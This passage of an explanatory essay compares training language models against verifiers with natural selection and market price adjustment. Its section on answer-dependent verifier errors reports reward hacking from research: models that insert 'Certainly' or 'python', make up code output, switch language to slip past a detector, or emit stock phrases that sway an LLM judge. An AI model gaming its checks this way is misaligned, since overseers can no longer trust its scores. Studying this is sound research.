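3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the marks.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

If two of the eight answers pass, each passing answer scores +1.73 and each failing answer scores −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

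Two numbers describe a verifier's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The difference between them is J:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses at random has a J of 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two verifiers on the same set of maths problems. A program that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

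### The sign of J

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, January 2026) works out how J affects training. In the simplest version of its model, p is the probability of a wrong answer to a given problem, and training changes p by changing a single number z, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

1. The expected change in z is proportional to p(1 − p) times the average score of wrong answers minus the average score of right answers.
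2. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.
3. Right answers pass at the rate TPR and wrong ones at the rate FPR, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the marks, σ. Right answers therefore score J/σ more than wrong ones on average.
4. Combining these gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every other factor on the right is positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, p drifts at random.

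For two competing types, the replicator equation is dp/dt = p(1 − p) times the difference in fitness. Training follows a similar equation, with J/σ in place of the fitness difference. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice because training changes the shares only indirectly, through z. Learning is therefore very slow when right answers are rare, and with a perfect verifier it is fastest when the model answers correctly half the time. In a fuller version with several correct methods, the method most common at the start eventually crowds out the others.

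Suppose a model gets 20 out of every 100 answers right, and a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J is 0.3. The verifier passes 18 right answers and 48 wrong ones. Most of the answers that pass are wrong, but 27% are right, up from 20% before selection. If each round's answers had the same mix as those that passed the round before, 94% would be right after ten rounds.

If the verifier instead passes 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.1. It then passes 10 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so the share of right answers falls to 17%. After ten rounds it is about 4%. GRPO changes the mix more gradually, but in the same direction.

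Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a verifier is useful for training. With the original mix of 20 right and 80 wrong answers, the verifier with a J of 0.3 marks only 50 of the 100 correctly. A verifier that rejected everything would mark 80 correctly, but its J would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from it.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba. They trained it to write Python programs for 10,239 problems and flipped the verifier's marks at random, at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt after training. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

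| J | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The order matches the prediction, and training with the verifier whose J was −0.1 almost eliminated the model's ability to solve the problems. The formula suggests a slower fall for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues think part of the reason may be that the training program gave a mark of zero to answers that ran over the length limit, which would have lowered J further.

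The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ because σ differs. When 87% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.19 for the strict verifier and 0.44 for the lenient one, so by the formula, learning is more than twice as fast with the strict verifier.

The paper claims that, while J is positive, random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The experiment can't confirm this, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the results for positive J were still up to six percentage points apart. Even in theory, the claim doesn't hold when training penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, as many training programs do, because p then settles at a level that depends on J.

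Other experiments with random errors give the theory mixed support. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers flipped the marks on 40% of the questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on a maths test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the marks were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. J was 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts slower learning at worst.

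### Answers the model never produces

If p is exactly 1, the formula gives no change, whatever J is. A verifier can't pass a right answer that the model never writes, just as evidence can't raise a prior probability of zero. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is how long it takes to sample a right answer. If one answer in a million is right, about one group of eight in 125,000 will contain a right answer.

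Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make a model's existing methods more reliable, but can't be counted on to add new ones. Researchers disagree about this, and much of the argument is over a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@50 of over 99%. If training makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, its pass@1 rises to 60%, but its pass@50 falls to 60%.

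*The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly reports that trained models consistently did better on a single attempt, but the original models often did better when allowed many attempts. It concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve.

Experiments with random marks suggest the same thing. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on a maths test after training with random marks, and 29.1 points after training with correct ones. Since J was zero for the random marks, the theory predicts only drift. One explanation is that details of the training method amplified habits the model already had. Another is that the model had seen the test before, since it could complete more than half of the problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. The gains from random marks largely disappeared on a newer test, and models from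 other families gained little or got worse.

The opposing case begins with the objection that pass@k gives credit for a right number even when the reasoning is faulty, which may happen if a model has enough attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that trained models do better by that measure at every value of k.

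*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on simple tasks it can already solve sometimes lets it combine them into longer solutions that it did not produce before. This is plausible because a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time solves the whole problem only 0.6% of the time, but at 95% per step it solves the problem 60% of the time. The formula for p doesn't account for this because it treats each problem separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on easy problems can therefore make correct answers to a hard one common enough for the verifier to find.

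The dispute was still open in October, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) listed studies on both sides. One of those studies recovered much of the benefit of training without training the model, by starting the original model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright". The strict limit holds for a problem that the model can never solve and that no other training affects. How often real problems meet both conditions is an empirical question. Making each step more reliable may be enough to produce what looks like a new ability.

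### Errors that depend on the answer

The J result's main weakness is that it treats the error rates as given. They stayed fixed in the Python experiment because the researchers flipped marks at random. A real verifier tends to make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. If wrong answers with that feature pass, training makes them more common, and the false positive rate rises. This is one way reward hacking arises, in which an AI system earns high scores without doing the intended task.

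*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors in marking by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. With correct marks, the models went from about 20% right to about 90%. Random errors only slowed them down. Rejecting right answers in a particular format also only slowed them down, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English caused only a longer delay. One model switched to Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

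Passing wrong answers did much more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, and learning stalled because nearly everything passed. In another test, the verifier passed any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of its usual reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% when answers were marked correctly. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

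The "python" result contradicts the J threshold. That verifier still passed every right answer, so J could fall towards zero as more wrong answers passed, but could never become negative. The theory therefore predicts slower learning and then drift, but training collapsed. The prediction failed because wrong answers did not all pass at the same rate. Those containing "python" passed as reliably as right answers, so the reward did not favour right answers over them, and the code was easier to produce.

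The initial error rate predicted the results no better. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the true answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the results were worse, apparently because the marks now pushed the model's answers consistently too high or consistently too low.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically how rewards can rise while correctness falls, again with a verifier that never rejects a right answer. They then trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to set rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. No one could have detected the problem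 from the training record alone, because it would have been identical if every accepted answer had been right. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of answers were correct.

These researchers deliberately built a weakness into their verifiers. Evidence from ordinary verifiers is more varied. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model used as a judge that could be swayed by stock opening phrases. After training against it, 94% of the answers were the words "Thought Process:". In another case they describe, incomplete tests for Python programs passed some wrong solutions throughout 800 steps of training, but these errors did not become more common, and the model's accuracy on other problems did not fall.

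## What natural selection needs in order to improve organisms

In natural selection, an organism's score is the offspring it leaves, so there is no separate verifier that could pass a poor organism by mistake. Judging whether organisms have improved therefore requires a standard other than that score. Biologists who study microbes often grow later organisms in direct competition with their ancestors in the same environment, and count the later ones as better adapted if they outgrow the ancestors. By this standard, selection can fail to improve organisms even when the fittest leave the most offspring in every generation.

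### Inherited differences

Suppose a farmer grows a field of potatoes from one plant. The plants are clones, so the differences in their yields come almost entirely from soil, water and light. The farmer replants tubers only from the best tenth of the field, which yielded 1 kilogram per plant more than the average. The heritability is zero, so the breeder's equation gives a response of 1 × 0 = 0, and another twenty years of the same selection will not raise the yield.

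In a field of mixed varieties, yields might have a genetic variance of 0.1 and an environmental variance of 0.3. The heritability is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and selecting plants that are 1 kilogram above average raises next year's average by 0.25 kilograms. Selection uses up this genetic variance, and the new variation that replaces it ultimately comes from mutation. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so mutation also reverses some of the improvement from selection.

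### Chance in small populations

Even a helpful mutation starts in a single organism, which may die before it reproduces. The population geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to everyone. In a population of N organisms with one copy of each gene, a mutation that changes relative fitness by s has a probability of about

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

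A new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1/N probability of spreading to the whole population, since each of the N copies of the gene is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. The table compares two population sizes.

| Effect of the mutation on fitness | Chance of spreading, N = 100 | Chance of spreading, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1% | 1.10% | 0.20% |
| None | 1.00% | 0.01% |
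| −0.1% | 0.90% | About 4 in a trillion |

In the small population, N times s (Ns) is 0.1, and a harmful mutation spreads almost as often as a helpful one. In the large population, Ns is 10, and the helpful mutation spreads 20 times as often as a neutral one, while the harmful one almost never does. Random drift overrides selection when Ns is well below one.

In 1937, Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero, as *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* recounts. The geneticist Michael Lynch's answer, the drift-barrier hypothesis, is that selection stops improving copying accuracy once the remaining gains are too small to overcome drift. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* gives the size of those gains in sexual species. A gene variant that raises the mutation rate lowers its carrier's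 fitness by roughly as much as one generation's extra mutations do, because recombination soon separates the variant from the mutations it has caused.

Suppose such a variant causes one extra harmful mutation per 100 offspring, and each mutation lowers fitness by 1%. The variant then lowers the average fitness of offspring by 0.01%. In a population of a million, Ns is 100 and selection removes the variant, but in a population of a thousand, Ns is only 0.1 and the variant can spread by chance.

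The broad pattern across species fits this hypothesis. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, vertebrates have mutation rates per letter of DNA two to three orders of magnitude higher than those of single-celled organisms with huge populations. It is less clear whether the hypothesis explains differences among vertebrates. Laboratory evidence also suggests that greater accuracy is physically possible. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, microbes that had lost a major DNA repair system quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means. But drift is not the only possible explanation for why copying isn't more accurate. Accurate copying takes time and energy, and a higher mutation rate can be an advantage when some of the mutations are beneficial.

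Drift can also make a population worse. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, kept populations of a virus that infects bacteria so small that drift overwhelmed selection. Fitness fell but then levelled off, mainly because beneficial mutations became much more common as fitness declined. This was presumably because there are more ways to improve a damaged virus.

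### The error threshold

Copying errors can defeat selection even in an infinitely large population, as the chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971. Suppose a genome has L letters and copying gets each letter wrong with probability u. One "master" sequence leaves σ copies for every copy that any other sequence leaves.

1. A copy of the master contains no errors with probability Q = (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−uL).
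2. If the master makes up a share x of the population, average fitness is σx + 1 − x.
3. If errors never turn a mutant back into the master, the master's next share is x′ = xσQ/(σx + 1 − x).
4. The share stops changing when σx + 1 − x = σQ, which gives x = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1).
5. This is above zero only if σQ is greater than 1, which means that

L < ln σ / u

With an error rate of 1% per letter and a master that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals, the limit is about 69 letters. In a genome of 50 letters, 61% of copies are perfect and the master settles at 21% of the population. In a genome of 100 letters, only 37% are perfect. The master then leaves 2 × 0.366 = 0.73 perfect copies for each copy that a mutant leaves, so it dies out although it is still the fittest sequence. A larger advantage doesn't help much because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the advantage. Increasing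 the advantage from twofold to tenfold raises the limit from 69 letters to 230, whereas keeping it at twofold and cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the limit to 693.

This is a serious problem for theories of the origin of life. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls an error rate of 1% optimistic for the earliest replicating molecules, and puts the corresponding limit on genome length at about 100 letters, enough to encode a chain of 33 amino acids. More accurate copying requires more elaborate molecules, which take a longer genome to encode, and a longer genome requires more accurate copying. *Hypercycle* calls this Eigen's paradox.

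The exact limit depends on the assumption that all mutants are equally fit. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* objects that the usual model unrealistically has no lethal mutations. If every mutation were lethal, the master would make up all the survivors at any error rate, though there might be too few to sustain the population. *Quasispecies Made Simple* describes a model in which no threshold appears. *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* uses a more detailed model and still finds that the threshold depends on length, as in the formula, and is roughly inversely proportional to it.

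### Muller's ratchet

A finite population that reproduces without sex can lose its best genomes even when the error rate is below Eigen's threshold. Suppose each offspring receives an average of U new harmful mutations, each of which lowers fitness by s. In the standard model, the expected number of organisms with no harmful mutations is

n₀ = N e^(−U/s)

With N = 1,000, U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, about seven organisms carry no harmful mutations. Eventually, by chance, they all die without leaving a mutation-free offspring. The best remaining organisms each carry one harmful mutation, and in time they die out by chance too. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* calls each loss of the fittest class a "click". The ratchet stops in an infinite population, because chance never eliminates a whole class there, but Eigen's threshold still applies.

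Sex can reverse a click of the ratchet, because two parents with different harmful mutations can have a child with neither. Even a little sex may be enough. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models a population of 1,000 plants and estimates that without recombination the ratchet clicks once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the assumptions. In the model, if 6% of reproduction involves recombination, the class with the fewest mutations returns within one generation.

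The Amazon molly, an all-female fish that reproduces clonally, is a difficult case for the theory. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* calculates that, under a range of realistic assumptions, the species should already be extinct. Either some of those assumptions are wrong or the fish has a way of slowing the ratchet. *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate* notes that asexual vertebrates are rare and mostly of recent origin, as one would expect if the ratchet eventually drove them extinct. But the same pattern would appear if asexual lineages died out because they couldn't combine separate beneficial mutations quickly enough.

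### Peaks, valleys and mazes

Whether a mutation is beneficial often depends on the organism's other genes, which is called epistasis. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured these effects as a fitness landscape. Each genotype is a location, its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away, and its height is its fitness. If mutations are rare, a population moves uphill one mutation at a time until it reaches a local peak, where no single mutation would help. Local peaks correspond to the local minima that can trap a small neural network during training.

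Suppose genotype ab has a fitness of 1, Ab and aB each have 0.9, and AB has 1.2. A population at ab cannot reach AB by selection alone, because either mutation is harmful without the other. It would have to drift through one of the less fit genotypes or acquire both mutations at once. If each mutation were beneficial regardless of the other gene, the fitness landscape would be smooth, with a single peak. With n genes that each have two variants, any uphill path on a smooth landscape reaches the peak in at most n steps.

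Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied the DNA sites where three proteins attach to turn genes up or down. They varied eight letters of each site and measured how strongly more than 30,000 variants of each site regulated a gene. The three resulting landscapes, in which height is the strength of regulation, were very rugged, with over 2,000 peaks each. In simulations, about 10% of populations reached a peak of strong regulation, significantly more than on comparable random landscapes. Strength of regulation equals fitness only if stronger regulation is always better.

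A population might also fail to reach any peak. Kaznatcheev (2019) argues in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* that on some finite landscapes an uphill walk does not end reasonably soon, though it must end eventually. Biologists since Wright have tended to assume that such walks are reasonably short.

A small example shows how a walk can become so long. Suppose three genes each have variants 0 and 1, and fitness rises in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation. The only peak is 100, which is one mutation away from 000. But a population that started at 000 and always happened to acquire the smallest available improvement would pass through all eight genotypes. On a landscape built the same way from 20 genes, the same kind of walk would take 1,048,575 steps.

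That population was just unlucky, since a shorter path was available from the start. The earlier paper *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) gives stronger results. Some landscapes have a single peak that can be reached from anywhere in fewer than n steps, yet a population that picks uphill steps at random takes, on average, a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n. On other landscapes, where each gene's contribution depends on only two other genes, every uphill path from some starting points is exponentially long.

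The broadest claim covers populations whose fitness doesn't rise at every step. Finding a local peak belongs to a class of problems, called PLS, that most computer scientists think no algorithm can always solve quickly. If some combination of sex, drift and large mutations could quickly reach a local peak on every landscape, simulating it on a computer would be such an algorithm. So if most computer scientists are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on every landscape. A population on a hard landscape can still improve, and may keep improving for an extremely long time because it never reaches a peak.

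These worst-case results don't establish that hard landscapes are common. Kaznatcheev chose worst-case analysis because biologists had no good data on which to base an average. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) identifies a large class of landscapes on which simple uphill steps reach a peak quickly. But *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) shows that on many landscapes the time needed to find a new function grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when selection favours changes towards the target over a broad region. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) finds exponentially long climbs even when the network of interactions between genes is close to a simple chain.

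We still need data to learn how often real organisms face such landscapes. The maps by Westmann and colleagues aren't enough, because exponential growth in the length of a climb is hard to detect in sequences of only eight letters. A long record of one population's fitness is more informative because it can show whether improvement stops.

### The long-term E. coli experiment

The longest such record began on 24 February 1988, when Richard Lenski filled 12 flasks with nearly identical *E. coli* bacteria. Each day, someone moves 1% of each population into fresh medium with a little glucose. These cells multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive.

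Researchers measure fitness by mixing an evolved population with a reference strain and letting the two compete for the same glucose. A harmless genetic marker makes one strain's colonies red and the other's white, so counting colonies at the start and end gives each strain's growth. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates.

Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested two formulas for this slowdown, both fitted to data from the first 50,000 generations. In each, w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is time in generations.

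- The ceiling model is w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431), so fitness can never exceed 1.70.
- The power law is w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095, so fitness rises ever more slowly but without limit.

The researchers ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They tested nine populations, because standard competitions no longer worked for the other three. The ceiling model predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. Fitness rose in all nine populations, by an average of 5.1%.

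This result is stronger evidence than the fit to the earlier data, which barely differs between the two models. When Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the original measurements in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, the correlation between model and data was 0.837 for the power law and 0.826 for the ceiling model. The power law also fit better when they measured fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation.

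Neither study can show that fitness has no limit, because a model with a higher or more slowly approached ceiling might fit equally well. But the populations had clearly not stopped at a peak after 60,000 generations, although as late as 2007 Silander and colleagues could describe a plateau as the most consistent finding of experimental evolution. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment restarted at Michigan State University at generation 82,000 in September 2025, and that a colleague froze the samples for generation 82,500 that November. For generation 82,500, the power law predicts a fitness of 1.78 and the ceiling model predicts 1.66.

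Fitness gains can slow even without a maze-like landscape. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* explains that two ordinary processes together produce a power-law slowdown. Beneficial mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so many of those mutations are lost. The landscape also looks fairly smooth near the start, judging by the first five mutations that spread in one population. One population may still have reached a poor region of the landscape. It had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000, which should have left it the most room to improve, but it gained the least over the next 20,000 generations.

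The experiment also shows that a high mutation rate helps when useful mutations are still available. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's, and these three had the highest fitness at every time point tested.

### When fitness depends on the others

A strain that outcompetes its ancestor isn't necessarily more productive when grown alone. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved *E. coli* yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows in its own flask, partly because the evolved cells are larger. A simple model by Fink and Manhart shows why selection need not correct a low yield. In the model, two strains in one flask share the glucose, so any glucose that a more efficient strain leaves unused is available to both. The number of cells a strain makes per unit of glucose therefore doesn't affect which strain wins.

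Competitors can also change the size of a strain's advantage. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) competed strains carrying one or two beneficial mutations from the early experiment, starting one strain at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the mixture. In about 80% of the pairs, relative fitness depended on the strain's share, and the advantage usually shrank as the strain became common. One reason is that a fast-growing majority uses up the glucose sooner, which leaves its advantage less time to build up. If a mutant grows 10% faster, for example, the growing period is about 9% shorter when the mutant dominates.

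This complicates the long fitness record, which relies on comparisons with reference strains. If B beats A and C beats B, C should beat A by the combined margin, but Ascensao and colleagues found several groups of strains for which this calculation was clearly wrong. The rising curve shows that the bacteria improved against the reference strain, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do against other rivals.

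Selection sometimes lowers the average fitness of a population. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose microbes meet at random in pairs, and cooperators release an enzyme that takes energy to make and digests food for both. The table shows how many offspring a microbe leaves.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
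|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 |

If cooperators make up a share p of the population, a cooperator leaves an average of 3p offspring and a defector leaves 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. The defector is always ahead, by 1 + p, so the replicator equation gives

dp/dt = −p(1 − p)(1 + p)

Cooperators therefore decline from any mixed starting point. Average fitness is p × 3p + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p², which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. Applying the step-by-step form of the equation to a population that starts with 90% cooperators gives these figures:

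| Generation | Cooperators | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Selection favours the fitter type in every generation, as Fisher's theorem describes. In the continuous version, when 90% of the population cooperate, the variance in fitness is 0.32, and selection by itself raises average fitness at that rate. But the spread of defectors leaves everyone with worse partners, which lowers average fitness at a rate of 0.53. On balance, average fitness falls by 0.21 per unit of time.

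The outcome depends on which microbes meet. Suppose a fraction r of each microbe's encounters are with its own type, perhaps because offspring stay near their parents, and the rest are random. A cooperator's fitness then exceeds a defector's by 3r − 1 − p(1 − r). If r is greater than one half, the difference is positive whatever the share of cooperators, so cooperation spreads and average fitness rises. A breeder can create a similar effect by selecting whole groups instead of individuals, as in the experiments on caged hens described in the section on qualities that the measure leaves out.

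## How prices and profits steer markets

Two feedback loops steer a market economy. In one, the price of a good rises when buyers want more than sellers offer, and falls when sellers offer more than buyers want. In the other, firms close if they keep losing money and may grow if they are profitable. The price loop resembles gradient training, and economists and computer scientists have proved a lot about when it settles. The profit loop is closer to natural selection, and most of the evidence about it comes from records of which firms survived.

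### Price adjustment as gradient descent

In 1874, the French economist Léon Walras described the price loop and called it tâtonnement, or "groping". Sellers announce prices, buyers respond with the amounts they want, and each seller raises the price if demand exceeds supply and lowers it if supply exceeds demand. Prices are in equilibrium when excess demand, which is demand minus supply, is zero for every good.

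The simplest setting is a Fisher market, in which each buyer has a fixed budget and there is a fixed supply of each good, which counts as one unit. Suppose also that doubling everything in a buyer's basket doubles the buyer's satisfaction. Price adjustment then moves downhill on the function

φ = sum of all prices − sum over buyers of B ln c

where B is a buyer's budget and c is the lowest cost of one unit of satisfaction at current prices. Avigdor-Elgrabli, Rabani and Yadgar (2015), in *Convergence of Tâtonnement in Fisher Markets*, use the fact that the slope of φ is minus the excess demand. For the price of apples, the reasoning goes as follows:

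1. A small rise in the price adds the same amount to the sum of prices, which contributes 1 to the slope.
2. It also raises c. If the cheapest basket that gives one unit of satisfaction contains h apples, c rises h times as fast as the price. (The buyer may also change the basket slightly, but it was already the cheapest, so this saves almost nothing.)
3. B ln c therefore rises at the rate Bh/c.
4. The buyer can afford B/c units of satisfaction, so Bh/c is the quantity of apples that the buyer demands.
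5. The slope is 1 minus the total demand for apples. Since the supply is 1, this is minus the excess demand.

Raising the price of whatever is in excess demand is therefore a step down the slope of the function, which is bowl-shaped and so has no poor local minima. At the bottom, the division of goods maximises the sum of each buyer's budget times the logarithm of that buyer's satisfaction, though nobody in the market is trying to maximise it. A buyer with twice the money gets twice the weight in this sum.

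Suppose buyers with £100 between them always spend £60 on apples and £40 on pears, and there is one crate of each. Both crates start at £50. Buyers want 60/50 = 1.2 crates of apples and 0.8 crates of pears, so the excess demands are +0.2 and −0.2. Avigdor-Elgrabli and colleagues study the rule

new price = old price × (1 + ε × excess demand)

With ε = 0.4, apples rise by 8% to £54 and pears fall by 8% to £46. The next step takes them to £56.40 and £43.60. Each step removes 40% of the remaining gap to equilibrium, so after ten steps apples cost £59.94, against an equilibrium price of £60.

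This rule is also a form of the replicator equation. Each good's share of the total of all prices grows in proportion to its excess demand. The average excess demand, weighted by price, is zero because buyers spend exactly their budgets.

### How fast prices settle

The slope of φ depends on demand, so its curvature depends on how strongly demand responds to prices. *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2023) measures this response by an elasticity, E. E is the largest percentage change in any buyer's demand for a good when a price changes by 1% and the buyer spends just enough to stay equally satisfied. After T steps, φ exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times (1 + E²)/T.

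If buyers want goods only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, E is zero. If E is 3, the guarantee requires ten times as many steps. E is infinite for linear buyers, who switch entirely to whichever good offers the most value for money, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Prices in a market of linear buyers may never settle exactly. Nan, Gao and Kroer (2024), in *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets*, give an example in which one buyer has £1 and values two goods equally. Suppose the goods cost £0.50 and £0.60, and each price changes by £0.10 times the excess demand. The buyer spends all £1 on two units of the cheaper good, so the excess demands are +1 and −1. The prices swap, the buyer switches goods, and the prices swap back. This continues for ever, although both goods would sell out if each cost £0.50.

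The cycle is small because the steps are small. Nan and colleagues prove that, with a small enough fixed step size, prices in linear Fisher markets approach the equilibrium exponentially fast until they are within a certain distance of it, and that this distance shrinks to zero with the step size. They also simulated a market from film ratings, with raters as buyers and films as goods. Larger steps brought prices near the equilibrium sooner but left them further from it. Small batches have a similar effect in network training, but in these markets the cause is the buyers' abrupt switching. Shrinking the steps over time fixes the problem in both cases. *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium* (2025) develops a faster rule that also reaches the exact equilibrium prices.

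Even in a Fisher market, the convergence results don't always hold when people trade unpleasant tasks, or chores. *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores* (2025) gives an example with two chores and a single equilibrium in which the simple price rule diverges.

### Scarf's economy

The Fisher market is well behaved because buyers' budgets are fixed. In most of the economy, people's incomes depend on the prices of what they sell, so a price change affects demand by changing both what buyers pay and what sellers can spend.

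*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) describes an economy with three people and three goods. Each person owns one unit of a different good and wants equal amounts of that good and one other. The owner of good 1 also wants good 2, the owner of good 2 also wants good 3, and the owner of good 3 also wants good 1. The economy is in equilibrium only when all three prices are equal.

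Suppose the prices of goods 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.71. The first person can sell a quarter of their unit of good 1, buy three quarters of a unit of good 2, and keep the other three quarters of good 1. The third person wants 0.32 units of good 1, so total demand for it is 1.07 units. Only one unit is available, so its price rises, although it is already the most expensive good. Demand is high because the high price has made the good's owner rich, and the owner wants to keep most of it.

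If each price changes at a rate equal to its excess demand, the sum of the squares of the prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. When the squares add up to 3, the equilibrium prices are 1, 1 and 1, so their product is 1. The product in the example is 0.53, so the prices never reach equilibrium and instead circle it forever. No function like φ can exist for this economy, because prices that always moved downhill on it could never return to their starting point.

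The result is even worse if prices change in separate steps, because they then spiral outwards, as Goktas, Chura and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tractable General Equilibrium*. Their own rule makes a trial price change, measures excess demand at the trial prices, and uses that to adjust the original prices. Among step-by-step rules in which each good's price responds only to demand for that good, it is the first known to converge in Scarf's economy.

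Scarf thought instability was "a relatively common phenomenon", since other examples with less extreme preferences also cycled. Economists had already proved convergence for economies in which all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good always increases demand for the others. Scarf's goods are complements, which people want together. Scarf left open whether real economies cycle, whether people want goods in such awkward combinations, or whether the price rule is wrong. Kumar and Shubik (2004) show in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* that an equilibrium can be unstable under one price rule and stable under another.

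### Laboratory markets

Real markets rarely have an auctioneer who collects everyone's demands before anyone trades. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, tested whether prices would settle without one. Each student received a card with a private limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. Students shouted offers, and anyone could accept one. Each new trading period began with the same limits.

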